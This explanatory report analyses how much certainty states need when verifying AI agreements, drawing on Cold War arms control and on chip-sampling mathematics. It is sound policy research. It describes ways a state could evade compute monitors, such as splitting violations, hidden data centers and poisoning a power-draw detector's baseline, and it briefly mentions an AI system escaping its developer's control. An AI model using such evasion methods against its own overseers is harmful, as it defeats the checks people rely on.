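# How much certainty is worth paying for in verifying AI agreements: money, security, delay and slower computation

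## What is being checked, and what does checking cost?

Verification is how each party to an international agreement checks whether the others are doing what they promised. Governments have verified nuclear weapons agreements for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear programmes on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. Work on verifying AI agreements began only a few years ago, and much of it is still untested in practice.

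Two rival states may both dislike the idea of a secret AI race, but neither will limit itself on trust alone, because a state that holds back by itself falls behind and gets little safety in return. Checking can remove some of the fear of being the only one to hold back, though never all of it. It also takes time and money for inspectors and equipment, exposes secrets, and uses computing power that would otherwise do useful work. A state that wants to be surer of its rival usually has to give up more time, money, secrecy or computing power.

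In computer security terms, the verifier is the party that checks, and the prover is the party that must show it complies. In an agreement between two states, each state plays both roles. They mostly check hardware. An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models, usually housed in a data center. The most advanced models need thousands of these chips for months, so chips are a practical thing to count. Algorithms and data are harder to track because they fit on a small storage device, and electricity use doesn't reveal much by itself because electricity has so many other uses.

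In early December 2026 the United States and China had held talks on AI and made some promises, but they had no agreement that limits AI and lets each side check the other. At a September summit in Washington they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) listed among the results of a meeting without major breakthroughs. They also agreed to hold a dialogue about AI by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) in Axios. By mid-November neither government had said publicly which incidents the other should hear about, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to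 keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, with no mention of military use. Neither account describes any means of checking. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

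### An invented agreement

There is no real treaty to examine, so this section uses an invented example. Two rival states each have one million declared AI chips. Each agrees to declare every training run (the long computation that turns data into a model) above a set amount of computation before it starts, and to let the other state monitor the run. The violation to catch is an undeclared run on 20,000 of one state's chips, or 2 percent, for three months. That run would use 60,000 of the 3 million chip-months that the state's declared chips supply over the same period. We also assume that this is the significant violation, meaning the smallest breach that would harm the other state enough to need a response.

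The rule, though not the numbers, follows a reference case in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any later alteration. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access when something looked wrong. The rule does not cap what either side may build.

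Daley concedes that an agreement to give advance warning is weaker than a cap, but he thinks it plausible where both sides expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to last. If a large enough lead in AI turned out to be permanent, the leading state would have no reason to give warning, and checking would not change that. The two-state set-up also simplifies the problem, since other countries host chips that either party could rent.

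### Four things to establish

Showing that a state made no undeclared run is a large and vague task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides it into four subgoals. These are designed so that if all four hold, the prover cannot have used large amounts of AI computation in breach of the rules.

The verifier has to establish that the prover has accurately described the work its chips did. A prover could report that 20,000 chips spent three months answering users' questions when they were training a new model. Confirming that the chips were busy would not show that the report was false.

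Declared work must also obey the rules. A state might report its run honestly and still break the agreement, for example by starting before it gave notice or by shutting the monitors out. Checking for such violations is the easy part of verification if the rules require only declaration and monitoring. Checking becomes hard when an agreement sets conditions on the models themselves, such as passing a test for dangerous capabilities, because someone has to run the test on a model its owner wants to keep secret.

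Known chips must do no undeclared work. A prover could break this rule by leaving the run out of its reports. It might list the 20,000 chips as idle or under repair, or it might spread the secret work across all million chips, so that each spends about 2 percent of its time on it. The remedy is compute accounting, which means checking that declared work explains nearly all the computation that the known chips performed.

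There must also be no hidden data centers, because a prover whose declared chips are watched too closely can move the same run to undeclared ones. Enough chips have no known owner to make this possible. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Most of the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. The violation in the example needs one in every thousand chips worldwide.

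A prover has to defeat only one of these four checks, and a sensible prover picks the easiest. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the whole regime as about as strong as its weakest subgoal. Take some invented odds. Over three months the verifier would notice the 20,000-chip run with probability 90 percent if the prover misdescribed it, 99 percent if the prover ran it openly in breach of the conditions, 80 percent if the prover left it out of the records of a known data center, and 30 percent if it took place in a hidden one. The detection probability of the regime is then the minimum:

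P = min(0.90, 0.99, 0.80, 0.30) = 0.30

Raising the 80 percent to 95, even at great expense, leaves P at 30 percent, while raising the 30 percent to 60 doubles it. So the first question about any proposed check is whether it strengthens the weakest subgoal.

By this standard, research effort looks badly distributed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals concentrated on monitoring chips in known facilities and gave less attention to finding hidden ones. They also expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as violations come to need less computation, because a small facility looks like any other building. Technical work has a similar emphasis. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data moving in and out of a computing cluster. This would help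 with checking accuracy and undeclared work by known chips, but the paper explicitly excludes undeclared hardware, so even a recorder that worked perfectly would not change the 30 percent.

The minimum rule is an approximation, and Baker and colleagues name two ways it can go wrong. First, the cheating method with the lowest risk of discovery may be the most expensive, so a prover might accept a higher risk to avoid building a secret data center. Second, a prover can split the violation between methods. Suppose either of two methods carries a 60 percent risk of discovery for the full 20,000 chips, and the prover puts 10,000 chips into each. If the risk for each half is 30 percent and the two are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent, so splitting lowers the prover's risk. If the risk for each half is 40 percent, the combined risk rises to 64 percent. To leave a margin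 for splitting, Baker and colleagues suggest designing each check to catch a violation half the size of the one that matters. In the example, that means looking for 10,000 chips, or 1 percent of the declared total, which makes every check harder.

### Six sources of evidence

The same working paper sorts the available methods into six layers. Each layer is a group of similar methods that together address all four subgoals, so it could in principle verify compliance without the other layers.

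- Chip features are security functions built into AI chips, which could for instance keep logs of what each chip ran.
- Network taps are devices, vetted by both sides, that record data passing between chips so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work.
- Analog sensors, such as power meters, give an estimate of how much computing a data center did in total, to set against the sum of what the prover declared.
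- Whistleblower programs give staff a protected and private way to report a violation, and a reason to use it.
- Interviews put questions to the people who work with the chips, in the hope that a false story will come apart.
- National intelligence activities gather evidence through informants, hacking and intercepted communications, often without the other side's cooperation.

Satellite images appear in the paper only as a supplement. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until these had undergone much more research and testing. The three methods that rely on people needed far less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices a secret run requires and how loyal those people are. In late November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues from several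 countries, still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

### Four costs

Money is the simplest cost to describe. It pays for devices, inspectors, secure rooms and sometimes new chips. Baker and colleagues warn that a state may have to replace chips whose built-in security is too weak, which in the example could mean up to a million chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model of a pause in frontier AI to derive a ceiling on this spending. In the model, the pause lasts only while each country's gain from it is at least as large as the cost of enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, so the ceiling is the smaller of the two countries' gains. Some checks are cheap, such as having an inspector read the training records on the prover's premises without special equipment, but the inspector would then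 learn any secrets in those records.

Verification can weaken security by revealing information to a rival or a thief. The most valuable information is the model weights, the numbers that a training run produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Lists of data centers are less sensitive; Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. States can protect the weights by analysing them inside a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both parties have inspected and secured and that releases little more than a verdict, though this costs money. They could also ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, but producing one for a large training run would take far more computation than the run itself.

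Verification can involve several kinds of delay. States may wait years for equipment, a lawful training run may wait for clearance, and a verifier may wait for results while a violation continues. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers can work on the four subgoals in parallel, which helps shorten the wait for results. In Gan's model, waiting gets worse over time because computing power grows during a pause, so a secret programme catches up with the frozen frontier sooner and the other side has less time to respond. States could start earlier by using features that chips already have. Several manufacturers offer confidential computing, which keeps data hidden during processing and attests which program ran, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with it. However, Baker and colleagues expect the current versions to be hackable, so a state that hurries may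 expose its secrets.

Verification can also slow computation by taking chips away from other work. The clearest case is re-execution, which means running a sample of the declared work again to check its result. Repeating 1 percent of everything that a million busy chips do would keep about 10,000 chips busy full time. Power meters barely slow the chips, but they also establish little. Using measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a prover who planned for the meters could hide extra computation equal to at least 41 percent of the declared machine's capacity. Letting the verifier re-execute declared work, under the tightest restrictions they considered, lowered the limit to 5.9 percent, which is still almost three times the 2 percent in the example. In the extreme case, chips do no work at all. The regime Koopmanschap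 and Barten describe would switch off any hardware that verification cannot cover and keep checking that it stays off.

Daley argues that in AI these problems make one another worse to a greater extent than the familiar list suggests. Better AI tools for analysing monitoring data would detect more violations, but they would also let a rival infer more from the same data about things the agreement never covered. If the prover responds by releasing less data, the verifier is less sure, and domestic opponents of the agreement can cite the remaining doubt to demand more access.

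## How sure must a state be before it accepts limits?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. An underground explosion could look like an earthquake to the seismometers of the day, so verifying the ban would require on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, the United States asked for seven, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground.

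### Three inspections or seven

Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. No seismologist had calculated either one, and both sides changed their numbers as if bargaining over a price, which supports his view. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and the Soviets countered with three. The Soviets withdrew that offer in late 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies, but by February 1963 they were again willing to discuss two or three. The American figure fell in the meantime. In a letter to Khrushchev, published by The American Presidency Project, President Kennedy wrote that his side had come down from 12 to 20 inspections to eight to ten, and that he had hoped for an equivalent Soviet move.

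Better instruments may explain some of the American retreat. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the deadlock in March 1963, gives the official position that the Soviets could hide underground tests below five kilotons and that ruling this out required seven inspections a year. It adds that advances in seismology had made the demand look unwarranted. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed, while Khrushchev often said that more than three would be tantamount to spying. No number gave the Americans the certainty they wanted while keeping Soviet exposure within the limit Khrushchev would accept.

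The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* records that in April the State Department was still instructing its embassy in Moscow to explain, if asked, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections. On July 15 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three. The American and British negotiators saw no use in arguing. They put on record that they preferred a complete ban but would accept a ban limited to three environments, without inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

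Washington's doubts about verifying a ban on small underground tests therefore left it with no limit on underground tests of any size. The National Security Archive notes that the treaty made underground tests routine and helped both sides continue developing weapons. Nobody knows whether the Senate would have approved a deal with five inspections. Still, a state that holds out for more certainty has to consider what it would lose if the talks fail.

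### Adequate, effective or complete

Officials in Washington began arguing continuously over how much checking is enough once the United States and the Soviet Union started limiting weapons they cared about, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter asked for "adequate" verification. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives their working definition. American intelligence had to notice any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk or affected the strategic balance, early enough for the United States to respond effectively. Smaller breaches could go undetected. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the Senate he thought this was safe because the Soviets would be in a double bind, unable to cheat enough to matter without being caught.

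Reagan's officials replaced "adequate" with "effective". Eugene Rostow, who ran the government's arms control agency, kept the demand for timely warning of real threats and added that the rules should leave fewer ambiguous situations. Ambiguity causes suspicion even when it turns out to be innocent. The best-known definition came a few years later from Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan. While the Senate was considering the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), he told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and so deny the other side the benefit of it. This is close to the old "adequate" standard but usefully adds that the response must take away what the cheat gained. Krass had already concluded in 1985 that the problem was the same under either word.

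Krass finds two kinds of argument among critics who wanted to catch every breach. The legalistic one is that small violations show how a partner treats its promises, and that a state which lets them pass invites larger ones. In the other, critics presume that the partner is cheating and ask it to prove otherwise. Krass calls this the metaphysical school. Its slogan, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden", is true by definition, so no evidence can count against it. A verifier can't prove that there are no violations, though it can in principle prove that one occurred.

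Krass favors, mostly for practical reasons, a standard of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. A system that must catch every violation has to watch more closely and more widely, so it produces more false alarms, meaning signals of a violation by a party that is complying. These alarms erode the confidence the system was meant to build. In the book's *Conclusion*, he argues that nearly 40 years of arms control support no other workable standard.

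Krass acknowledges several weaknesses in the standard. People interpret "significant" and "respond effectively", which sound technical, according to what they already believe about power. Those who thought a secure ability to retaliate was enough could tolerate a fairly large Soviet violation, while those who thought a modest lead in warheads brought political leverage could not.

The numbers can also be very hard to defend in public. Under one proposal for ending the production of nuclear explosives, verification would count as adequate if it could reveal secret production equal to 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. About 1 percent a year could therefore go undetected, or roughly a tonne of plutonium, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. This was small compared with the arsenals of the time, but Brown thought a president who called such verification adequate would quite likely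 end up on the front page of the New York Times.

A minister defending the AI agreement in the running example would have the same trouble. If the verifier designs its checks to find 10,000 undeclared chips out of a million, the minister is accepting that a secret run on 9,000 chips might go unnoticed.

The standard also leaves open how likely detection has to be. Krass observes that a verifier may want a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation, while a 30 percent chance might be enough to deter a cheat. He finds no objective way to choose between them, because the choice depends on how hostile the two sides are and on the consequences of a successful violation.

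### Two views of New START

According to a US arms control agency publication that Krass quotes, whether verification is adequate should depend on how friendly or hostile the states are, how much risk a violation carries, how easily the injured state could respond, and what the treaty is worth politically. In 2010, experienced Americans weighing these same considerations reached opposite conclusions about one treaty.

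The START agreement of 1991 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 nuclear warheads each on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. To verify compliance, the two sides used 12 types of on-site inspection and exchanged recordings of missile test flights. The United States also kept up to 30 monitors at the Russian missile factory in Votkinsk. START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, lowered the limit on deployed warheads to 1,550 and relaxed verification. It dropped the permanent monitors, required less sharing of flight data, and allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

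Thielmann (2010) defended the lighter approach in *New START Verification* as negotiators were finishing the treaty. He argued that START's drafters had guarded against cheating scenarios that were improbable even during the Cold War. Nitze had warned of an "impending strategic imbalance" in 1976, when, by Thielmann's account, the United States was widening its lead in warhead numbers and accuracy.

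Since then the Americans had gained other ways to be sure. The resolution of commercial satellite images had improved from 25 metres in 1988 to 2.5 metres by 2010, and Thielmann presumed that secret satellites had improved too. Each side had learned how the other's forces worked from fifteen years of inspections. Russia had lost the test ranges of Kazakhstan and the missile factories of Ukraine, and its relations with Washington were better. With these changes, a verifier could manage with fewer visits.

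Paula DeSutter, who ran verification at the State Department from 2002 to 2009, weighed much the same considerations and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Verification and the New START Treaty* (DeSutter, 2010), she wrote that Russia had violated every agreement it ever had with the United States and that the American satellite system was "broken". She also thought that cheating became more dangerous as the number of permitted warheads fell, because each hidden warhead would matter more.

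That last idea goes back to Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who argued in 1961 that inspection must grow as arsenals shrink. Krass doubted this because governments had become more demanding about verification as arsenals grew hugely after 1961, whereas Wiesner's argument implied they should have become more relaxed. To Krass, suspicion seemed to rise and fall with the size of arsenals. But his evidence comes from a period of growing arsenals, so we can infer little from it about what happens when two suspicious states make deep cuts.

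Under New START, only ten inspections a year would count warheads on missiles, covering 2 to 3 percent of the force, according to *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith, 2020). Bryan Smith, who analysed the treaty as a staff member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, saw no logical way to infer the number of warheads on the whole force from those few missiles, because the treaty let any missile carry any number of warheads.

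A small sample of inspections is fairly good at detecting widespread misreporting, though it could easily miss a handful of false reports. That suits a standard concerned with significant violations. If Russia had misreported the load on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors picked missiles at random and counted correctly, ten inspections, a year's worth, would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one false report. Two years of inspections would raise that to 88 percent.

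Smith's better point is that the treaty let both sides keep spare warheads and load them quickly in a crisis. He cites an estimate that Russia could increase the number of warheads on its missiles by about a third. American intelligence agencies thought cheating unlikely because legal preparation was more attractive. No inspection would have helped, and there would have been little time to respond.

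Ten years later, Smith conceded that Russia appeared to have complied with New START. But he added that nobody could really know, because "we've never found anything successfully hidden", a slogan Krass had rebutted in 1985.

DeSutter's suspicion of Russia looks more justified given its conduct under another treaty. Smith writes that while the Senate was debating New START, Russia was preparing to break the INF Treaty with a banned cruise missile. Rose Gottemoeller, who had been the chief American negotiator of New START, pointed out that monitors at Votkinsk would not have caught this, and Smith replied that their job was only to count missiles at a declared factory. Both are right, because extra checks at a declared factory can improve the count there but don't reveal violations elsewhere. Thielmann's appeal to improved relations was weaker, since relations soured badly within a few years.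 A state can keep what it has learned about a rival's forces even if relations worsen, but it can't rely on goodwill lasting as long as the treaty.

A hypothetical example shows how much prior trust matters. Two officials in the same ministry read the same clean report from a check that, they agree, would catch the 20,000-chip run 70 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm. One had put the chance that the rival was cheating at 5 percent and now puts it below 2 percent. The other started at 60 percent and is still at 31 percent. The check would have to catch the run about 99 percent of the time to bring the second official's estimate below 2 percent too.

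### Certainty about 80 percent of the chips

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) address this question most directly for AI, in a short section of the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*. They ask how certain the verifier must be that the prover is complying. In their opening thought experiment, a foolproof system covers 80 percent of the prover's computing hardware, and the verifier must decide how much to worry about the other 20 percent. They say there is no short answer, because it depends on why the states wanted the agreement.

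In the running example, a 20 percent gap leaves 200,000 chips unverified, ten times as many as the secret run needs. Even perfect verification of the other 800,000 would be nearly useless for catching that run, though it would be more useful to a state that only wanted a general picture of its rival's AI work. The gap would be less alarming if it consisted of consumer graphics chips rather than the newest AI chips, because Harack and colleagues think consumer chips are unlikely to play a key part in training the largest models.

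No agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, they write, even for the activities its verification system covered, because perfect certainty was never practical. The INF Treaty came fairly close, after years of negotiation and with a tight focus on a few kinds of missile. Even so, telling a banned missile from a very similar permitted one took special effort.

States may well be able to finely adjust how much certainty they get when verifying AI agreements. They could turn many of the hardware tools up or down, and combine them into independent systems that give several chances to catch a violation. Oversight of staff does not scale the way oversight of hardware does, so states might have to accept much less certainty in an agreement about what researchers may work on.

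Harack and colleagues give no figure for how certain a state must be, and leave political leaders to weigh certainty against time, cost and security risks. This gives a government little guidance, and the older list of factors (hostility, risk, response and benefit) is still more useful for setting a figure.

Brown's double bind does not carry over easily to AI. It worked because a militarily important cheat needed factories, test flights and missiles, which are all hard to hide. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that better algorithms will get much more out of the same number of chips and that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centers with little loss. If those assumptions hold, the smallest violation that matters will keep shrinking. Eventually a training run could be small enough to hide but still big enough to matter,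 and "adequate" verification would lose its main reassurance.

### When a lead might last

People who want very high certainty in verifying AI agreements usually worry about a decisive lead. If one secret training run could give a state a permanent advantage, the other side would have no later chance to respond, so a standard that depends on responding in time would not protect it.

Krass describes the usual way of measuring such a risk, which is to multiply the chance of a successful violation by the harm it would do. Let q be the chance that the rival tries the secret run, P the probability of detecting it, L the loss if it goes unnoticed, and B the value of the agreement. The state should accept the limits if

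q × (1 − P) × L < B

Say the rival is as likely as not to try. If an unnoticed run would cost four times what the agreement is worth, the state needs a detection probability above 50 percent. If it would cost 200 times as much, the state needs more than 99 percent. For a loss without limit, no verification is good enough. (The sum treats q as fixed, although better detection should also make the rival less likely to try.)

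In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances in AI, because they think AI far beyond human ability could lead to human extinction. Verification is central to their plan because the parties would not trust one another.

But the calculation above leaves out what happens without an agreement. A senator once asked Brown how his wife would feel if he came home and told her that he had been "adequately" faithful. Brown answered, "I suppose it would depend upon the alternative offered". The alternative to an AI agreement is an open race, in which the rival may train on all one million of its chips and win the lasting lead anyway. Write r for the chance of that, and c for the chance that a secret run, if nobody notices it,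 wins the lead. The agreement lowers the state's risk of falling permanently behind if

q × (1 − P) × c < r

The size of the loss cancels out because it is the same on both sides. Suppose for now that q is still one half and that an unnoticed run would certainly win. A state that gives its rival a 30 percent chance of winning an open race is safer with the agreement if the chance of detection is above 40 percent. A state that is well ahead, and gives its rival only a 5 percent chance, needs a chance of detection above 90 percent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The state that expects to win has the most reason to insist on near-certain detection, and an enormous loss is not by itself enough reason to require it.

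The terms of the agreement matter just as much, because they affect c. Under a freeze, the complying state stops developing, and a rival that cheats can get far ahead. Under the rule in the running example, both states keep developing and only have to declare their large runs, so a secret run on 2 percent of one side's chips might produce a nasty surprise but would rarely decide the contest. If c is one in ten, even the leading state in this example is safer with weak checks than with none.

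Scher and colleagues think an undetected run could be fatal, which makes c high and calls for strict verification. But they also think the race itself could be fatal, which makes r high, so even an imperfectly verified halt might be safer than no halt.

The case for modest assurance starts from the fear that suspicion will become an excuse for reckless acceleration. To prevent this, Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants each side to see enough of what the other fears and what it is doing about it. Daley's advance-warning agreement is part of the same case. He thinks it makes sense when the losses from an emergency scramble to catch up would exceed whatever a state could gain by hiding its work.

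Fear of accidents may also lower the temptation to cheat, since an AI system that escapes its developer's control endangers the state that built it. However, this works only if a state worries about its own accidents. A state that trusts its own engineers and worries only about the other side's accidents has as much reason as before to hide a training run.

So the two camps are largely discussing different agreements. A state that thinks leads last and that it is winning can reasonably demand near-certainty before accepting a freeze. States that both fear surprise need much less certainty to exchange warnings. The camps still disagree about whether an early lead in AI lasts, a factual question that nobody has settled. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, offers a standard that both camps could accept, that it makes sense for a state to hold back only when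 it has "sufficient confidence" that its rival is bound as well. But "sufficient", like "adequate", doesn't specify how much confidence is enough.

### What verification cannot supply

Verification can show a state whether its rival is keeping a bargain, but it can't make the bargain attractive. Daley says that it cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none, and that he assumes such an interest without showing that it exists. Even with perfect verification, the leading state from the example above, with its 95 percent chance of winning, would be trading a likely victory for a draw. If it prefers the likely victory, no amount of verification will persuade it to accept limits.

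Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. More reliable checking would not remove this objection and could strengthen it, because it would hold China in second place more firmly. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

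Thorbecke wants to keep AI safety out of the wider economic contest. She reports a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. A threat might get a state to sign when an appeal to common danger fails, but it would also tend to confirm that warning. A state that signs under pressure has more reason to cheat, so the verifier would need to be more certain that it is complying.

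*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026, in Fortune) reported that neither Trump nor Xi was seeking a slowdown before their September 2026 summit. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", and Forlini adds that many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Better chip monitoring would not have changed any of these views.

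The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into a shared interest in limits. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, their nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance before then. Nine months after the crisis, the two governments had signed a hotline agreement and were finishing the test-ban treaty, even though Khrushchev had just withdrawn his offer to allow inspections. The Council's claim is slightly overstated, because both sides had paused testing for almost three years at one point before the crisis. But verification had not improved enough to explain the change, and the Council notes that Chinese leaders have no similar experience to draw on.

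Krass doubted that verification would build trust over the years and that the shared interest would follow. He cited an experiment in which students supervised two workers but could watch only one of them closely. The two workers produced the same amount, but when asked which one needed more watching, nearly all the supervisors picked the one they had already been watching, apparently because they suspected that this worker had behaved only under supervision. Students in a laboratory may not behave as governments do, but the result fits Krass's wider view that evidence of compliance reassures only people who are already willing to be convinced.

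### Remaining doubt in domestic politics

A government that is satisfied with its verification still has to satisfy its opponents at home. They can object to an agreement without evidence that the rival has cheated, simply by showing that it could cheat undetected. That is true of every agreement to some degree.

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958 while they negotiated, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists technical uncertainty about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing among the problems in the talks. SALT shows the influence of politics more clearly, because the evidence stayed the same while the politics changed. Krass notes that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent Soviet compliance, and that the Reagan administration rejected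 the agreements on the basis of the same evidence. He concluded that disputes about verification often stand in for disputes about military doctrine and about whether to have arms control at all.

But Smith says that he and Senator Kit Bond, who led the attack on New START's verification, were both inclined to support a successor to START until the lighter checks changed their minds. Whatever the critics' motives, their doubts had an effect. New START passed the Senate by 71 votes to 26, whereas earlier nuclear treaties with Moscow had passed almost unanimously. As a condition of its approval, the Senate also required the president to certify each year that American intelligence could give timely warning of any Russian preparation to break out of the limits.

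A demand for more checking then has to go back to the other side, which will want something in return. An American negotiator quoted by Krass said the Soviets regarded every verification provision as a concession and expected one in exchange. They had some reason to, since access that reassures one state can expose weaknesses in the other. Krass suspected that Moscow had its own faction that saw secrecy as a military asset and thought it reckless to give it up for little in return. Each new demand from the Senate would have strengthened that faction's argument.

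## How much certainty does each additional check add?

A verifier cannot follow every one of a million chips, but it can look at a few of them at random. Suppose each check picks one declared chip and one moment in the three months, and establishes whether the chip was then doing the work its owner declared. If a fraction f of all chip time goes to undeclared work, each check has a chance f of landing on it. All n checks miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds the violation is

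P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The secret run in the example uses 2 percent of the chip time, so f is 0.02 whether the prover puts the run on 20,000 chips or spreads it over the whole million. The table shows how many checks the verifier needs for that run, for a run half its size (the safety margin that Baker and colleagues suggest), and for a run a tenth of its size.

| Chance of finding the violation | 20,000 chips (2%) | 10,000 chips (1%) | 2,000 chips (0.2%) |
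|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 69 | 347 |
| 90% | 114 | 230 | 1,151 |
| 95% | 149 | 299 | 1,497 |
| 99% | 228 | 459 | 2,301 |

Each check adds less certainty than the one before. The first adds two percentage points and the 114th about a fifth of a point, so going from 90 to 99 percent takes as many checks as reaching 90 did. The total number of chips barely affects how many checks are needed. A state with ten million chips would need the same 149 checks if its secret run used 2 percent of them. Spread over three months, that is fewer than two checks a day, and there is a 50 percent chance of finding the run in the first three weeks.

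These numbers are too optimistic because the formula leaves out most of the difficulty. Inspectors have to choose chips at random, because a prover who can guess which chip comes next will move the secret work elsewhere. The list of chips also has to be complete, because a random draw from declared chips can't select one in a hidden data center. Finally, checking a chip that was used in a violation must always detect the violation.

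The formula also assumes that the verifier can sample single chips, which may not be practical if inspectors have to check them in person. Suppose the million chips sit in 100 equal data centers, and the prover uses two of them entirely for the secret run. An inspector who checks whole buildings would have to visit 78 of the 100 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the two. Sampling chips would not save much travel, because 149 random chips would be spread across about 78 buildings. The small samples in the table keep inspection costs low only if the verifier can do most of its checks remotely.

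### When a check can miss

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculates its chance of detection by multiplying the chance of selecting a bad item by the chance of identifying it as bad. If d is the chance of identification, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − df)ⁿ. A check that recognises the secret run half the time needs 299 tries for 95 percent certainty, and one that recognises it a tenth of the time needs about 1,500. A weak check can therefore work if the verifier repeats it often enough, as long as its misses are random.

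In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 percent, in one audit and 68.6 percent over three. The paper recommends improving detection or targeting rather than adding auditors. Raising the 80 percent detection rate by a quarter has the same effect as inspecting a quarter more controls, so the advice depends on cost, because automated checks can raise the detection rate for almost nothing.

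The 68.6 percent figure assumes that a later audit may catch a fault that an earlier one missed. If the auditor instead misses the same fifth of faults every time, because nobody taught them what to look for, the chance of catching a fault over three audits is 63 percent, and more audits can never raise it above 80 percent. A prover hiding a training run will look for a way to disguise it that works in every audit.

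The best measurements of d for AI chips come from a single processor. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model learned the pattern of current during permitted work (answering queries and sitting idle) and flagged any five-second window that differed from it. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows with hidden training, including training disguised in five ways that were new to the model. A monitor that raised an alarm when the model flagged three windows out of five caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared queries, typically within three seconds.

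That puts d close to 1, but the test used a small model and disguises that nobody had tuned against the detector. Kimpson also found a way to bring d to zero. The verifier has to record its examples of permitted work on the prover's own chip, so a prover can slip some training into the recording. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one of the disguised runs completely. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work, so Kimpson concludes that a lack of alarms is no evidence that a monitor works.

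A verifier can test the monitor by running some training on purpose, but the test works only if that training closely resembles what a cheat would run. The spoiled monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so it would have passed a test that used no disguise. If d is zero for the disguise the prover uses, 10,000 checks are no more likely to detect the training than one.

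### What an alarm proves

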